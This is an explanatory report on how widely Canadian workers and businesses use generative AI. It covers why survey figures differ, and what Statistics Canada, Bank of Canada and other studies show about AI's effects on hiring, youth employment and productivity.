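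Ratios for low-use industries are also sensitive to errors. If 5% of non-users in the LFS mistakenly said they had used generative AI, perhaps because the question gave no examples, the rate in accommodation and food services would nearly double, from 5% to almost 10%, with no new users. The rate in professional services would rise only from 52% to 54.4%.

Most of Canada's new users work outside the three industries where use is highest. In the CSWC, professional services, education and finance had 25% of workers but 49% of users. Their users therefore made up 10.8% of all workers, and users in other industries made up 11.3%. If the three industries still had a quarter of workers in March 2026, and their average rate of use was about 59%, their users had grown to 14.8% of all workers and users in other industries to 21.1%.

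The rate of use rose slightly more in the three leading industries than elsewhere, by about 16 percentage points compared with 13. But three quarters of Canadian workers are in other industries, where the average rate rose from about 15% to 28%. Those other industries therefore account for nearly 10 of the 13.8 points of growth, and the leading three for only about 4.

Retail must have contributed to this. Canadian HR Reporter lists accommodation and food services as the industry with the lowest use in March 2026, at 16.3%, so the rate in retail was at least that high, up from 9% in the CSWC.

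Use also rose among tradespeople and transport and equipment operators, from 5.1% in the CSWC to the 14.7% that Roach reports for March 2026. Roach reports that 75.1% of managers used generative AI that month, compared with 38.3% of people across all management occupations in the CSWC. An increase of 37 points in 13 months would be far larger than in any industry in the table, so the 75.1% probably covers only senior managers.

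### The next surveys

As of early December 2026, the latest published results on workers' use were from March 2026. Statistics Canada asked the AI questions again in September with the same wording. The March results took about four months to appear, and a similar delay would put the September results at the end of January 2027.

The September survey will be a much better test of whether growth has slowed, because its results can be compared with March's without a change of survey. The share would reach about 40% in September if it grew by 0.75 points a month, and about 44% if it grew by 1.4 points. The LFS's margin of error is about one point in each survey, which is small enough to distinguish between these rates. The answers on current frequency will also show whether daily and weekly use are growing, without the problem of the 12-month window.

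The questions are part of TechStat, a programme to measure the use and effects of AI and other new technologies. The federal government announced it in Budget 2025, in November of that year, with $25 million over six years and $4.5 million a year after that. According to Statistics Canada's *TechStat*, the programme has five areas:

- technology use by businesses
- Canadians' use of technology, trust in AI and digital skills
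- AI use at work
- AI use in the federal government
- the economic effects, including on productivity

The agency planned to publish the first LFS results in summer 2026 and further data on an "annual or biannual" basis. It has not set out a schedule for 2027. "Biannual" probably means twice a year rather than every two years, since the March and September surveys are six months apart. TechStat is also meant to show which tasks workers most often use AI for, a question that was on neither LFS questionnaire.

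The Dais welcomed the programme but doubted that the agency had enough money for it. Its *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* (2025) notes that Statistics Canada must redirect the $25 million from its existing budget while facing cuts overall. Earlier cuts ended two surveys that tracked the use of digital technology, including one that covered businesses' adoption of AI. The same could happen to the LFS questions, and the agency can measure the trend only if it keeps asking them.

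CUPE had been calling for a programme like this because Canada lacked the data to understand how AI is changing workplaces. In *Budget 2025*, CUPE supports the new data collection but wants unions to help design it. Unions might, for example, want to know whether workers chose to use a tool or their employer required it, which the LFS questions do not cover. CUPE also criticises the budget for pushing AI into workplaces without protecting workers.

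## Why do other surveys give higher or lower figures?

In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada that they had used AI in the previous 12 months. In a survey of workers that the agency conducted within weeks of that one, 35.9% had used generative AI. Outside polls tend to give higher figures than the agency does. In the spring of 2025, when Statistics Canada found that 22.6% of workers used generative AI, one poll put use at 37% and another at 58%.

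### How Statistics Canada surveys businesses

The business figure comes from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions (CSBC). According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), the share of businesses using AI rose from 6.1% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. For the 2026 result, the agency drew a random sample of 21,105 businesses and organizations, stratified by region, industry and size. Representatives of 9,251 of them, or 44%, completed an online questionnaire between 1 April and 6 May. The sample includes only businesses with employees, which leaves out people who work entirely on their own.

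In its Canadian Survey on Business Conditions (CSBC), Statistics Canada asked about AI used "in producing goods or delivering services". A later questionnaire about planned use, *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026), uses the same phrase and gives machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The CSBC therefore covers more kinds of technology than the survey behind the 35.9% figure, but fewer uses.

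The gap between businesses and workers is even wider for generative AI alone. Of the businesses that used AI, 24.8% reported using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Copilot, or 4.8% of all businesses (0.248 × 19.2%). Some respondents may have put ChatGPT under "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28.2% of the businesses using AI reported. Even if no business chose both categories, the two together would cover only 10.2% of all businesses.

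### Does firm size explain the gap?

The CSBC gives a shop with two employees the same weight as a bank with thousands. Suppose one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not. Then 10% of the businesses use AI, but 91% of the workers are employed by a business that does.

The effect must be much smaller in Canada, because use rises little with business size. The rate was 19.9% among businesses with 1 to 4 employees and 27.8% among those with 100 or more. Both rates are above the overall 19.2%, so the average for businesses with 5 to 99 employees must be lower than that. Even if all Canadian workers were at businesses with 100 or more employees, the result would be 27.8%, about 8 points below 35.9%.

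The very largest employers may use AI more than others in that group, which would narrow the gap. But many people in a business that uses AI don't use it themselves. If half the people in such businesses did, a rate of 27.8% would account for only about 14% of workers.

The gap in AI use between large and small firms is wider in the United States than in Canada. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of US Census Bureau data, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of the workforce covered by the survey.

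### The effect of a narrower question

A roofing company owner who uses ChatGPT to answer emails could truthfully say that the company does not use AI to produce goods or deliver services, but would count as a user in the Labour Force Survey.

A change in the US survey shows how much wording can matter. The Census Bureau used almost the same phrase as the CSBC until November 2025, when it began asking about AI "in any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In separate articles, the technology news site TechInformed reports that the rate was about 10% under the old wording and that the change almost doubled it.

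A similar change in wording in Canada could raise the business figure from 19.2% to the mid-30s, close to the share of workers. The match would be a coincidence, since one figure counts businesses and the other counts people. But changing a few words in a question can shift a result by as much as the gap between the two Canadian figures.

The gap also varies by industry in the way we would expect if the wording mattered. In professional, scientific and technical services, 65.6% of workers used generative AI, twice the 32.4% of businesses that reported using AI. In agriculture, the rate for workers was nearly four times the rate for businesses (17.5% compared with 4.5%, though the business figure includes forestry, fishing and hunting). A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft advice for a client is plainly using it to deliver a service, but a farmer who uses one to draft a grant application is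 not using it to produce crops.

### Use that employers do not count

Some business leaders use AI themselves without regarding their business as a user. Chawla and Arnburg (2026), in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, analysed answers that the Bank of Canada collected from 314 business leaders in December 2025. About 70% personally used AI in a typical working week. When the bank asked how far their firms used it "in producing goods or delivering services", the answers were much more cautious:

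- 8% reported significant use.
- 21% reported moderate use.
- 29% reported very infrequent, experimental or pilot use.
- 11% planned to start within a year.

While 58% of firms made some use of AI, only 29% made moderate or significant use of it. The CSBC has no such scale, so a manager whose staff occasionally try a chatbot must answer yes or no, and many probably answer no. The bank's sample is small and follows each industry's and region's share of economic output, so its percentages do not describe the average Canadian business. It is useful here because it shows how many leaders fall between a clear yes and a clear no.

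Leaders also know less about their employees' use than about their own. In a company of 500 people, the person who fills in the questionnaire may not know who uses a free chatbot, and some workers hide their use. Few businesses had trained existing employees in AI. The share was 6% of all businesses, 19% of those with 100 or more employees, and 32.0% of those that used AI. Many of the 35.9% of workers who used generative AI must have learned in some other way.

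The US figures allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes. About 10% of firms used AI under the old wording and 18% under the new one, so the wording adds about 8 points. Firms that used AI employed 32% of workers, so firm size adds another 14. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts workers' own use of generative AI at about 41% in November 2025, based on the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. At least 9 points must therefore come from people whose employers reported no use, and probably more, because not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it personally.

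These figures come from different surveys, so the breakdown is approximate. Use rises less with firm size in Canada, so the question's wording and uncounted use probably explain more of the gap there.

### Barriers and plans

Businesses that do not use AI, like workers who do not, mostly say they have no use for it. In the CSBC, 40.0% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If none of these businesses used AI, they made up half of all non-using businesses. Among workers who did not use generative AI, 56.0% saw no application for it in their work. The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant was 41.4% among those with 1 to 4 employees and 21.3% among those with 100 or more.

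The most common barriers were cybersecurity or privacy concerns (13.4% of businesses) and cost (10.6%). Both were most common where AI use was highest. Information and cultural industries had the highest rate of use (42.3%) and the largest shares of businesses reporting cybersecurity or privacy concerns (30.9%) and cost concerns (23.6%). The pattern was similar for large businesses, 30.0% of which cited cybersecurity or privacy, compared with 11.6% of the smallest. Businesses that have never considered AI have no reason to worry about leaking data to it, so reports of barriers may well increase as use spreads.

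In the next round of the CSBC, Statistics Canada asked businesses whether they planned to use AI in the following 12 months. That round ran from 2 July to 6 August 2026, according to Investment Executive's *Businesses cheery ahead of trade spat*. HRD's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026) reports that 25.2% of businesses planned to use AI and 52.7% did not. The remaining 22.1% presumably did not know.

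So far, more businesses have used AI than planned to. In the third quarter of 2024, 10.6% planned to use it, and 12.2% reported using it the following spring. A year later, Statistics Canada (2025) found that 14.5% planned to use it, and 19.2% later reported doing so. If use exceeds plans by similar proportions again, it will reach between 29% and 33% in the spring of 2027.

This may be impossible to check against the same survey. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026) describes the summer round as Statistics Canada's "final business survey". The agency plans to start publishing new business statistics on AI through TechStat in 2027, and the questions may differ.

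### Canadian polls with higher figures

Three Canadian polls from the spring of 2025 found far more use than Statistics Canada did in the same months.

| Survey | Who answered | What counts as use | Result | Statistics Canada, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB) | 1,683 businesses, April to June | Generative AI for any task, at least once a year | 45% of businesses | 12.2% of businesses |
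| TD | Workers among 2,500 adults, March | AI tools provided by the workplace, however rarely | 58% of workers | 22.6% of workers |
| Environics Institute | 3,856 employed adults, March and April | AI programs, ever used to help with tasks at work | 37% of workers | 22.6% of workers |

CFIB's *AI Adoption and Workforce Training Investment in Canada* (2026) reports the 45% figure, which is nearly four times the CSBC result, probably because the CFIB asked a broader question. It asked how often a business used generative AI "to complete tasks", so a business that used it for one email a year would count. Asking "how often" instead of "whether" may also prompt more people to report some use. The CFIB also removed "don't know" answers, which raises the percentage slightly, and it surveys its own members, who may differ from businesses in general. Firm size cannot explain the gap, because the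 CFIB found a rate of 39% even among businesses with fewer than five employees.

Ipsos conducted the TD survey online. The 58% in TD's *Majority of Canadian workers are optimistic about AI but aren't ready* (2025) includes everyone who did not answer "never". Only 8% used the tools daily, 14% weekly and 13% monthly, so the other 23%, two fifths of all users, must have used them less than once a month. The question covered only employer-provided tools, which should lower the result. But it included AI tools of any kind, so some respondents may have counted automatic transcription or a search function in the company's software.

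In the 2026 edition of the TD survey, Ipsos reports that 59% of Canadians say AI makes them more productive in their job, a figure that is easy to mistake for a rate of use. It probably covers only people who use AI at work, as the equivalent result did in the 2025 edition.

The third poll's question is the closest to Statistics Canada's. Environics Institute's *Survey on Employment and Skills* (2025) asked whether people had "ever used" AI programs to help with tasks at work, and gave examples such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and Copilot. The main funder is the federal government's Future Skills Centre, according to Environics Institute's *The use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*, and the institute has no obvious interest in a high figure.

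Asking whether people have "ever" used AI also counts those who stopped more than a year before, but there cannot be many. For them to account for the whole 14-point difference, about 14% of workers would need to have used AI before the spring of 2024 and not since. But only 16.6% of workers used generative AI at all in the year to autumn 2024.

The breakdown by group gives a better clue. The table sets the Environics results beside Statistics Canada's averages from the CSWC.

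| Group | Environics, spring 2025 | CSWC average, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest workers (18 to 24; 15 to 24 in the CSWC) | 45% | 10% |
| Oldest workers (55 and over; 55 to 69 in the CSWC) | 23% | 15% |
| High school or less | 29% | 7.4% |
| University degree | 46% | 37.0% |
| Trades and transport (Environics includes labourers) | 28% | 5.1% |
| All workers | 37% | 22.1% |

The two surveys roughly agree about graduates, but differ by a factor of four or more for young people, those with little formal education and those in manual jobs. This is what we would expect if the Environics respondents were unusually comfortable with computers for their age, education and occupation. Most graduates work at a screen, so the ones who answer online polls may not differ much from the rest. But a 20-year-old warehouse worker who regularly fills in surveys on a laptop is probably more comfortable with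 computers than most warehouse workers of that age.

#### Why online panels tend to find more users

Most online polls draw on panels of people who take surveys for a small reward. In a recent Canadian study of AI described in Cukier (2026), the researchers picked people at random from the polling company Leger's panel and invited them by email. This makes the sample representative of the panel, but not of people who would never join one, and weighting by age or region cannot correct that. The "credibility interval" of ±2.2 points that Ipsos gave for the 2025 TD survey does not cover this kind of error.

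Careless answers may add to the problem, since some panel members click through the survey quickly to collect the reward. These errors raise the rate most in groups where few people use AI, which fits the pattern in the table.

Statistics Canada also collected many CSWC answers online, but from people it had first reached through a random sample of households. How people are selected probably matters more than whether they answer online. However, Bick and colleagues checked their panel against a postal sample and found that panels do not always overstate use.

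Angus Reid's figure for February 2026 is higher, at 70%, because it covers Canadians' use of AI for any purpose, including at home, rather than only at work.

### How does Canada compare with other countries?

Estimates vary just as much within the United States. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found rates from 5% to about 40% in surveys of firms and from 20% to 40% in surveys of workers. Crane, Green and Soto examined 16 surveys with results up to mid-2024, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). They concluded that differences in measurement explained part of the spread, and that every survey with repeated results showed rapid growth.

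More recent US figures are even further apart. In late 2025, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives, put the share of the workforce whose employers used AI at 78%. Census Bureau data from about the same time put it at 32%. Since both figures account for firm size, the difference must come from who answered and what they counted. An executive may count a pilot project in one department, or want the company to look modern.

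Question wording also distorts comparisons between countries. Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms have shown the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the contradiction to differences in the questions. The main European survey of firms asks about AI use in areas such as marketing, while the US survey used to ask only about its use in producing goods and services.

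The table lists foreign results alongside the closest Canadian figure.

| Survey | Population | What counts as use | Date | Result | Closest Canadian figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, US | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | May 2026 | 45% | 35.9% of workers, March 2026 |
| Gallup, US | Workers | Frequent use of AI at work | April to June 2026 | 30% | None |
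| European survey analysed by Henseke | Workers in 35 countries | AI at work | 2024 | 13.8% of men, 9.7% of women | 16.6% of workers, autumn 2024 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, new wording | Firms | AI in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% | None |
| Census Bureau, old wording | Firms | AI in producing goods or services | Autumn 2025 | About 10% | 12.2% of businesses in spring 2025, 19.2% in spring 2026 |

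The comparison with American workers is the most reliable, because both questions are about using generative AI in one's own job. Use is probably higher in the United States, but the 9-point gap is uncertain because the American respondents come from a paid panel and some Canadians answered for other members of their household. The American survey also leaves out people aged 65 to 69, who tend to use AI less. The European comparison is rougher, because some of the 35 countries are much poorer than Canada.

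The Census Bureau's current rate of 17% to 20% is close to Canada's 19.2%, but American firms answered a much broader question. They also reported on the previous two weeks instead of 12 months, which lowers their figure. The old US wording is closer to the CSBC's, and on that measure Canadian businesses were ahead, though the difference in time periods could account for their lead.

Growth rates are safer to compare than levels, as long as the question in each survey stays the same from year to year. Allen reports that the US business rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Canadian rate doubled in the year to spring 2025 and rose by 57% the following year.

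### Which figure does the federal government use?

The federal government bases its target on the business figure. On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy, AI for All, to raise AI adoption "from just over 12% to 60% by 2034" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The announcement didn't specify that these percentages refer to businesses, so a reader who then saw the 35.9% figure in July could easily conclude that Canada was already halfway to the target.

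The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) takes its 12% baseline from the 2025 CSBC. That baseline was out of date within a week, when Statistics Canada published the 19.2% figure on 11 June. Reaching the target of 60% by 2034 now requires an average increase of about 5 points a year. The rate rose by 7 points in the latest year, and at that pace it would reach the target in early 2032. Growth may slow before then, because 40.0% of businesses say AI is not relevant to them, and reaching 60% would require all the rest to use it.

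The strategy treats these businesses as needing persuasion. It reports that 78% of firms that have not adopted AI "don't see how AI benefits" what they sell, and calls this a "translation problem". This seems to paraphrase the CSBC answer that AI "is not relevant" to the business's goods or services. Some of these firms have probably overlooked a use for AI, but others may be right.

The strategy also describes a "major adoption gap" with other countries, with a rate of about 8% for small and medium-sized Canadian businesses, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29% to 42% in the leading Nordic countries. If the European figures come from the survey with broader questions, different wording explains part of the gap, as it did for the United States.

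The 8% is also hard to reconcile with the 12%. According to the strategy, micro, small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99% of Canadian businesses. If only 8% of those used AI, the rate for all businesses could not exceed 8.9%, even if every large company used it. The two figures must be based on different surveys, years or definitions.

The strategy puts the rate for individuals at 37%, which it ranks 15th in the world and calls "respectable". Its intended outcomes include AI training and jobs but no target for the share of workers who use AI.

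The adoption rate in 2034 could depend as much on how the government measures it as on what businesses do. One passage in the strategy defines the goal as 60% of businesses having "adopted AI tools", which is broader than using AI to produce goods or deliver services. By the CFIB's measure, the rate was already 45% in 2025. If TechStat uses a broader question in 2027, the official rate could jump even if businesses change nothing. The US Census Bureau started a new series when it changed its wording, and Canada would likewise need a new baseline.

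## Has the spread of generative AI changed jobs in Canada?

As of August 2026, Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or led more people to lose or leave their jobs. Some groups have had a harder time, notably young programmers and unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI, but other changes in the economy could explain this.

The 35.9% figure can't show whether generative AI has eliminated jobs, because it covers only people who have jobs. Suppose 359 of 1,000 workers use generative AI, and employers then replace 50 of the non-users with it. The next survey would cover only the remaining 950 workers, so the share of users would rise to 37.8% and the lost jobs wouldn't be counted. Statistics Canada also didn't ask users whether their pay, hours or duties had changed. To look for effects on jobs, economists compare occupations where AI could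 do much of the work with other occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Employment from 2022 to 2025

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, compares employment and job vacancies across the three occupational groups of the exposure index. It uses Labour Force Survey data on employees in the ten provinces from January 2015 to December 2025, and the agency's quarterly survey of job vacancies up to the third quarter of 2025. If AI were replacing many workers, employment should have fallen behind in exposed jobs with low complementarity, such as data entry, accounting and software development.

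Employment in those jobs kept growing. The table gives approximate changes from November 2022 to December 2025.

| Employees | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Men in exposed jobs with low complementarity | +10% |
| Women in exposed jobs with low complementarity | +5% |
| Aged 15 to 29, all jobs | +5% |
| Aged 30 to 49, all jobs | +10% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +10% to +20%, depending on the exposure group |
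| Trades certificate or diploma | +20% in exposed jobs with high complementarity, +10% in low-exposure jobs, none in exposed jobs with low complementarity |
| High school or less, or other education below a bachelor's degree | Little or none |

Within each category of gender, age and education, growth did not differ significantly between the three exposure groups. Vacancies also fell at about the same rate in exposed, low-complementarity jobs as in low-exposure jobs.

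For the smaller categories, a result of "not significantly different" is weak evidence that there was no difference. Among people with trades certificates, employment grew by 20% in one exposure group and not at all in another, yet that gap was not statistically significant. The test could easily fail to detect an effect of several percentage points on one kind of worker.

Employment growth among young people also looks weaker after accounting for population growth. From 2022 to 2025, the number of people aged 15 to 29 grew by 9% but their employment grew by 5%, so a smaller share of them had jobs. The number of people aged 30 to 49 grew by 11%, and their employment grew almost as fast.

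Mehdi and Frenette's index goes back to 2015, which allows a longer comparison. Among men, employment in exposed, low-complementarity jobs grew by about 3.1% a year before November 2022, compared with 0.5% in low-exposure jobs. Afterwards, growth in the exposed jobs stayed at about 3.1%, while growth in low-exposure jobs rose to a similar rate. AI could be part of the reason the gap closed, if it held the exposed jobs back while the rest of the labour market sped up. A simpler explanation is that restaurants and other low-exposure employers were recovering from the pandemic and hiring many of the newcomers who arrived in those years.

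Mehdi and Frenette cannot rule out several other influences. Vacancies surged in late 2021 and 2022 as the economy reopened, so a comparison starting in November 2022 begins near the top of a hiring boom. Immigration then rose quickly, especially among international students looking for work, and trade tensions with the United States began in early 2025. Low-exposure jobs may also have been losing work to older kinds of automation. If so, AI could harm the exposed jobs without opening a gap between the groups.

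### Hiring and job losses up to August 2026

Total employment changes slowly because most people keep their job from one month to the next. An employer who needs fewer staff can often stop hiring long before laying anyone off. Statistics Canada therefore examined hiring rates and separation rates, which cover everyone who quits or loses a job, in a study published in late October 2026. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), a Canadian Press report, describes the method and main results. The researchers, including Mehdi, used Labour Force Survey data on workers aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026.

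| Group | Hiring rate before November 2022 | Hiring rate before August 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 15 to 29, low-exposure jobs | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| Aged 15 to 29, exposed jobs with low complementarity | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% | −24% |

Hiring and separation rates mostly stayed within their historical range or continued earlier trends. Youth hiring fell most in the jobs where AI has the fewest uses, which is strong evidence that AI was not the main cause of the decline.

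This comparison is weaker evidence that AI had no effect. If, without AI, youth hiring would have fallen as much in exposed jobs as it did in low-exposure jobs, then AI raised youth hiring in exposed jobs by half a percentage point (a fall of 0.2 points instead of 0.7). Few economists would believe that. More likely, something else reduced hiring especially sharply in low-exposure jobs, which makes them a poor benchmark. Mehdi told The Canadian Press that tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth make AI's role hard to isolate.

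### Young programmers

The exposure index puts programmers in the same group as salespeople and office clerks, so it doesn't show how programmers fared on their own. Mehdi and Frenette found that employment in coding-intensive occupations, such as software engineering and web design, grew about as fast as employment in other occupations from 2022 to 2025. But workers aged 30 to 49 accounted for most of the gains, while the number of programmers under 30 stagnated.

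We would expect this pattern if experienced programmers now give a coding assistant the work they once gave to juniors. Some American researchers have also found weaker employment growth among young software developers since ChatGPT's release.

The main alternative explanation for the drop in coding hiring is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. Hiring in coding jobs rose above 5% around 2020 and 2021, according to CityNews. It was down to 2.5% in the months before ChatGPT and has since fallen to 1.9%. ChatGPT therefore can't have caused at least four fifths of the drop from the peak, because that part happened before its release.

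Over-hiring becomes a less convincing explanation over time, since companies should eventually no longer have surplus staff. If hiring in coding jobs stays below 2% while it recovers in comparable professions, AI will be the more likely cause.

### Why are young Canadians struggling to find work?

The most detailed study of the wider youth labour market is *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026), published by the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, an Ottawa research institute. In the second quarter of 2026, the unemployment rate was 20.3% for people aged 15 to 19 and 10.1% for those aged 20 to 24.

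Unemployment can rise because more people lose their jobs or because fewer unemployed people find one. To tell these apart, Royer and Tapp estimated the probability that an unemployed person finds work in a given month:

*F* = 1 − (*U*₂ − *S*) ÷ *U*₁

*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the numbers of unemployed people in two consecutive months, and *S* is the number in the second month who have been unemployed for four weeks or less. Suppose that 100 people are unemployed in March and 90 in April, and that 30 of the 90 have been unemployed for four weeks or less. Then 60 of the original 100 are still unemployed, and *F* is 40%.

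By this method, weaker job finding explains 89.3% of the rise in unemployment since 2023 among everyone aged 15 and over, and all of it among people aged 20 to 24. Layoffs of young workers have stayed below their pre-pandemic level. The method counts people who give up looking for work as if they had found a job, so it probably overstates teenagers' chances of finding one. Their participation in the labour force fell from 52.3% to 45.9% between early 2023 and mid-2026.

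AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the hiring slump, although the small number of layoffs is consistent with it, since employers can use software to do the work of people who leave. The slump has hurt teenagers most, and 61.7% of employed teenagers have typically worked in shops, restaurants and hotels. Royer and Tapp used data from 1981 to 2019 to estimate how unemployment in each age group responds to the state of the economy. Since mid-2024, unemployment has been higher than a weak economy would explain only among teenagers, and not among people aged 20 to 24, a group that includes many new graduates looking for a first office job.

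Royer and Tapp point to other causes. Vacancies have fallen fastest in the occupations that employ the most young people. Non-permanent residents, such as international students and temporary workers, rose from 3.6% of Canada's population in 2021 to 7.6% in late 2024, which increased competition for entry-level jobs. Employers in retail, accommodation and food services have also changed whom they employ. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, the number of teenagers working there fell by 18.2%, while the number of workers aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree rose by 54.3%.

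AI could have contributed to that last change indirectly. A graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst may take a job in a shop, and a teenager who would have had that job stays unemployed. The loss would appear in low-exposure work, so comparing exposure groups would not detect it. Royer and Tapp don't claim this has happened, and they cannot separate new graduates from temporary foreign workers in their data. They also warn that the public LFS data are not detailed enough to repeat in Canada the American studies of AI and young workers.

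### What employers and unions report

Only about 6% of businesses that used AI said they had cut staff because of it in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, according to Mehdi and Frenette. The share of businesses using AI doubled over that time, so the share of all businesses that had cut staff because of AI also rose, but only from about 0.4% to 0.7%. *AI on the Horizon*, an article from the Canadian research organisation Signal49, reports that Statistics Canada found no change in employment at almost 90% of businesses that adopted AI. That leaves about 4% or 5% that added staff or gave some other answer.

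These percentages are shares of businesses, not jobs, and they can leave out losses outside the business. A publisher that stops paying a freelance translator has not reduced its own staff, and neither has a consulting firm that uses AI to take clients from a competitor.

Many more businesses have changed how they train and organise their staff than have cut jobs. In the spring of 2026, 44.4% of businesses using AI told Statistics Canada they had changed their training or staffing practices. Training for existing employees, which 32.0% reported, probably accounts for most of these changes.

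CUPE reports that people who do transcription and captioning have already lost work to AI. The account is credible because converting speech to text is one of the tasks AI does best. A union hears directly from members who lose work and can notice a problem early, but its reports do not show how many people are affected.

The Labour Force Survey covers the whole country but can't measure changes in small occupations. It has about 60,000 employed respondents, each representing roughly 350 workers. An occupation with 3,500 workers would have about ten respondents in a typical month. If a third of those workers lost their jobs, the number of respondents would fall by about three, which could easily happen by chance.

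### Does software set the pace of work?

AI can also change a job without removing it. Statistics Canada reports that in the CSWC, 24% of workers who used AI or automation said software set their pace of work, compared with 16% of all workers. The gap between users and non-users is larger, because "all workers" includes the users. At least 22.1% of workers used one of these technologies, so the rate among non-users was at most about 14%.

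The rate also differed widely between technologies, so the 24% cannot be taken as the rate for generative AI. A worker picking orders in an automated warehouse has to keep up with the machines, while someone drafting a letter with ChatGPT usually decides when to ask for the next version. A call centre worker may have software that both suggests replies and times each call. The comparison also does not show that adopting AI took control away from workers, because employers may have introduced it mostly where software already governed the work. Testing this would require a survey of the same people before and after AI was introduced.

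### Has AI raised productivity?

Canadian businesses that use AI are 16.8% more productive than those that don't, according to Statistics Canada's *Economic and Social Reports, April 2026*. The researchers linked a survey of businesses' digital technology to administrative records on the same firms, so the result doesn't rely on self-reported time savings.

However, the researchers attribute much of the difference to the kinds of firms that adopt AI. Firms that already do research and development, use cloud computing and data analytics, or train their staff in digital technology are far more likely to use AI. Many would probably be more productive than their competitors even without it. The 16.8% difference therefore doesn't estimate what another firm would gain by adopting AI. The figure also covers all kinds of AI, including systems that predict demand or inspect products.

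TD research cited by Signal49 found no significant effect of AI adoption on productivity or employment over three years. Royer and Tapp found unusually fast productivity growth in retail, accommodation and food services, but generative AI is unlikely to have caused it. Accommodation and food services had the lowest rate of generative AI use of any industry in March 2026, and Royer and Tapp suggest that the shift towards older and better-educated staff partly explains the growth.

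### Are the effects small, or hard to see?

A simple calculation supports the view that the effects are still small. American figures on time saved imply that generative AI saves at most 2.0% of Canadian work hours. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, Canada would have about 420,000 fewer jobs than otherwise, or about 0.6% of employment for each year since ChatGPT's release. Workers and employers use much of the saved time in other ways, so the true effect should be smaller.

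The same calculation shows why even a loss of several hundred thousand jobs could go unnoticed. It would be hard to separate from the effects of a trade war and a surge in immigration, particularly if employers hired fewer people instead of laying workers off.

The best Canadian evidence for a hidden effect comes from economists at the Bank of Canada. They used a different exposure index that accounts for ethical and legal limits on AI, so it ranks nurses, teachers and judges among the least exposed workers. Using Labour Force Survey data, they estimated the gap between workers in fully exposed occupations and those in occupations with no exposure.

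| Measure | Gap in 2015–19 | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being unemployed | +1.9 points | +2.8 points |
| Probability that an unemployed person finds a job | −2.2 points | −13.9 points |
| Probability that an employed person becomes unemployed | 0.0 points | +0.1 points |

No real occupation is at either end of the bank's 100-point scale of exposure. For two occupations 30 points apart, the gap in job finding would have widened from about 0.7 to 4.2 points, which is still a substantial change.

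This result and Statistics Canada's finding on hiring could both be right, although they seem to conflict. A hiring rate includes people who move directly from one employer to another, while the bank's measure covers only the unemployed. If employers fill most jobs exposed to AI with people who are already working, unemployed applicants can do worse while the hiring rate barely changes. The two studies also start from different dates. The bank compares 2025 with the years before the pandemic, so part of the gap may have opened before ChatGPT existed. Results for each year from 2020 to 2024 would help show whether it did.

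Remote work is another possible cause, because it spread during the same years and in many of the same jobs. HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies. Junior hiring seemed to fall in occupations more exposed to AI, and also in those better suited to working from home. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two factors, the link with remote work remained and the link with AI largely disappeared. Since almost all Canadian employees who can work from home are in occupations exposed to AI, the bank's results could partly reflect the effect of remote work.

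Evidence from France makes it harder to rule out an effect of AI on jobs. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Departures have also fallen, and total employment has not differed significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Young people looking for a first permanent job could therefore face worse prospects even if total employment does not change.

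There are some signs that AI may be affecting young workers in Canada. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of people in their twenties working in well-paid occupations highly exposed to AI has slipped since 2022. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's Business Data Lab (2026) found that employment had grown in several industries where AI adoption jumped, but that youth employment had recently lagged. Its researchers think AI may be changing how careers begin in some sectors.

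The argument that larger effects are still to come rests mainly on timing. Mehdi and Frenette note that new technologies usually spread gradually, and most Canadian users still apply generative AI to a minority of their tasks. If replacing workers requires heavier use, three or four years may be too short to show it. Hiring in exposed jobs should then start to fall relative to hiring in other jobs as use deepens. Between 2022 and 2026, however, hiring of young Canadians rose in exposed jobs relative to other jobs.
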